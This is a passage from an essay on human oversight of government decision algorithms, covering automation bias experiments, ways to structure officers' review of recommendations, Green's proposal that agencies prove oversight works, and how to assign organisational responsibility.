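The earlier bail example, in which the official and the algorithm each had one clue between 0 and 1, shows how much this could help. When the official was too afraid to reject any recommendation, the lowest possible average loss was 0.375, the same as with no algorithm.

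Suppose the algorithm now recommends release when its clue is below 0.125 and detention when it is above 0.625, and makes no recommendation in between, so the official decides half the cases herself. If she understands that no recommendation means the clue is between those two values, the average loss falls to 0.1875, half its previous level. The loss is the same when the algorithm always gives a recommendation and she has no fear of rejecting it. If she ignores what the missing recommendation implies and decides as she would with no algorithm, the loss is about 0.28, still lower than before.

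These figures depend on an official who has useful information and weighs it correctly. The weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did not, and silence from the algorithm would give them more cases to get wrong. The proposal suits a caseworker with a full file and an interview better than an officer with 12 seconds at a booth, who has little information of her own. The result is also still theoretical. A test would have to check whether officials treat silence as leaving the decision to their own judgment, since some may read it as "not dangerous enough to flag".

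Silence might also create a new problem after a death. Suppose the algorithm gave a woman a moderately high risk score, the agency's rules hid it from the officer, and her husband killed her. The score would still be in the logs, so her family could argue under the *Osman* test that the police ought to have known about the danger. They would have a stronger complaint against the manager who decided to hide such scores than against the officer who never saw it. An agency should therefore be very cautious about silence when someone's life is at risk.

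A milder change is to show the prediction without a recommended action. The border officer would see the score of 82 without the word "search". Evidence from Kentucky suggests that removing the recommendation can matter, since most judges there already knew the risk level and the recommendation still changed decisions. But McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people may infer a recommendation from a score. A doctor may treat a high risk of disease as an instruction to order a test, and an officer who knows that most colleagues search at 75 will read 82 as a recommendation to search.

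The agency could instead withhold the recommendation until the officer has recorded an opinion. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of several invented defendants with help from a supposed AI system that gave wrong assessments. They judged more accurately when they had to record their own opinion before seeing the assessment.

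The experiment concentrated on wrong advice, so we can't tell from it how often people would stubbornly keep a first opinion when the advice was right. The participants were also members of the public with no prison experience. Still, recording a first opinion lets the agency see later which decisions the algorithm changed. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan before seeing the AI's result. But recording a first opinion takes time, and an officer in a hurry may learn to type anything just to reveal the recommendation.

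### Asking what the officer checked

An agency can hold an officer answerable for how she reached a decision, whatever the outcome. The best-known evidence that this makes people more careful comes from flight simulations by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a separate study in which the group used the same kind of task but did not vary accountability. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed 3.9 times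 on average, although the right answer was on the screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

In an experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had already found less automation bias among people who felt accountable.

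The same group had less success with professionals. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, pilots flew simulated flights in which an automated system sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals already feel responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the instruments more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

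Later tests are small. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors when the aid was right 60 percent of the time than when it was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Wilkins (2019), in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two studies of accountability with automation, this one and the one from 2000. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game and told half of them to expect an interview. They played differently from people who thought nobody was collecting data, but did not report feeling significantly more prepared to justify how they played.

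Reminding people of their duty may not make them more careful. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system's help, people checked more carefully after learning about the system's errors, but not after being reminded that the decision was their responsibility. An agency that adds "you are responsible for this decision" to the officer's screen may therefore make the officer a scapegoat without improving the officer's work.

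An agency should discuss a few randomly chosen decisions with each officer every month, including ones where she accepted the recommendation and nothing went wrong. The reviewer would ask what she looked at and what might have changed her mind. Her answers would help distinguish a proper check that ended badly from a lucky guess. Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability helps most when people expect it before deciding and face an unknown audience, and notes that workers usually know theirs. A caseworker who knows that her manager likes acceptances can prepare arguments for accepting, so someone outside her chain of command should do at least some of the reviews.

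Airports have another way to check whether staff are paying attention. The European Union's paper describes software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. A welfare agency could similarly insert old cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. This would measure whether caseworkers notice faults, which an acceptance rate cannot do. The agency would have to make sure a test case never led to a real refusal. It should also use the results mainly for training, because caseworkers who fear a bad mark may start rejecting anything that looks like a test.

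### Making the agency prove that oversight works

All these changes assume that an officer can catch the system's mistakes if her agency treats her well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for a human check, and concluded that most research contradicts this assumption. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors. Green thinks these oversight policies help agencies defend bad systems and blame the people who operate them.

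Green would make an agency pass two stages before it uses an algorithm. In the first, the agency must write a report justifying why the algorithm is suitable. Green would forbid some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and whether the system is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If it wants people to oversee the system, it must show in experiments that they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. It must also plan how to monitor their oversight afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse to let the agency use the algorithm. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

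A test has to count both good and bad rejections. Suppose an agency gives its officers 200 old cases in which it knows the right answer, and the recommendation is wrong in 20. The officers reject four of the 20 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 180 right ones. They have raised the number of errors from 20 to 34, so they are no safeguard, even though they have shown they are willing to disagree. The agency could then change their training, their information or the time they have for each case and repeat the test, or give up the system.

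Such a test would create a record that managers had evidence of the problem before anyone was hurt. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, the police force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, according to Green. The police chief had admitted that the facial-recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green's rules would have required somebody to explain beforehand why detectives could be expected to catch nearly all of those errors.

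Green may be too pessimistic about some officers. Call screeners in Allegheny County, who had information that the algorithm lacked, rejected many faulty scores. This is a reason to test each arrangement separately, which Green also wants. A laboratory test could still mislead if it leaves out the queue of cars and the manager who counts rejections. Agencies may also design easy tests for systems they have already decided to buy. Public approval offers little protection to people who can't vote, such as the migrants whose cases IPIC ranks.

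### Time, authority and working conditions

The European Union's paper covers what the organisation owes its staff once a system is in place. It is not binding and does not state the European Data Protection Supervisor's official policy. It says that operators need real authority to override the system, enough time for the particular task, stable working conditions, and training that includes examples of the system's failures, and that they can use their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding. The EU's AI Act will require competent and properly supported overseers, but the paper says more about what could make them afraid to override.

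Two of its cases show how managers can stop staff from using a formal right to reject recommendations, a problem better software would not have solved. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the algorithm's profiles because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume.

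But giving officers more authority doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. The paper describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. If an agency wants fewer benefit claims, its officers may use extra freedom to refuse more people.

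The paper also recommends that organisations stop blaming the operator by default. If a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures did not help. These questions would have been useful at the invented booth, where the agency decided how many cars each officer had to handle. But investigators also need to ask whether the officer ignored something she could see. Otherwise, they will excuse people who had ample time and looked away.

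### Who answers when the organisation does?

When responsibility moves to the organisation, a victim may have no identifiable person to question. A court can order a ministry to pay with taxpayers' money while everyone who made a decision keeps the same job. If a committee writes an agency's justification report and nobody signs it, the report could be as vague about individuals as the 11 September commission's report, which Thompson criticised.

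An agency can fill every responsibility vacuum on the VerA form and still have a problem of many hands, because the form allows groups as answers. For example, the agency could name "the IT unit" as managing the data, even if nobody in the unit could say who approved a particular database.

Green's proposal would reduce officers' accountability depending on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably expect officers to oversee it. It need not remove all their responsibility, and an officer who ignores a driver's proof of mistaken identity would still have to explain herself.

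The agency could name one person for each duty involved in the decisions made above the officer. A manager would sign off on the threshold of 75 and record the error rates known at the time, and her successor would have to sign off on it again or change it. If a parliamentary committee later asked why the agency had searched so many innocent travellers, it could question whoever had signed off on the threshold. The agency would still pay the compensation, so the amount an injured driver received would not depend on what the manager could afford.

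This creates a risk that the agency will appoint a junior "AI lead" mainly so that it can name someone as responsible. The VerA comparison between responsibility and authority also applies here. If the manager who signs for the threshold cannot change it, or can suspend the system only with the approval of three directors, the agency should also record those directors as responsible.
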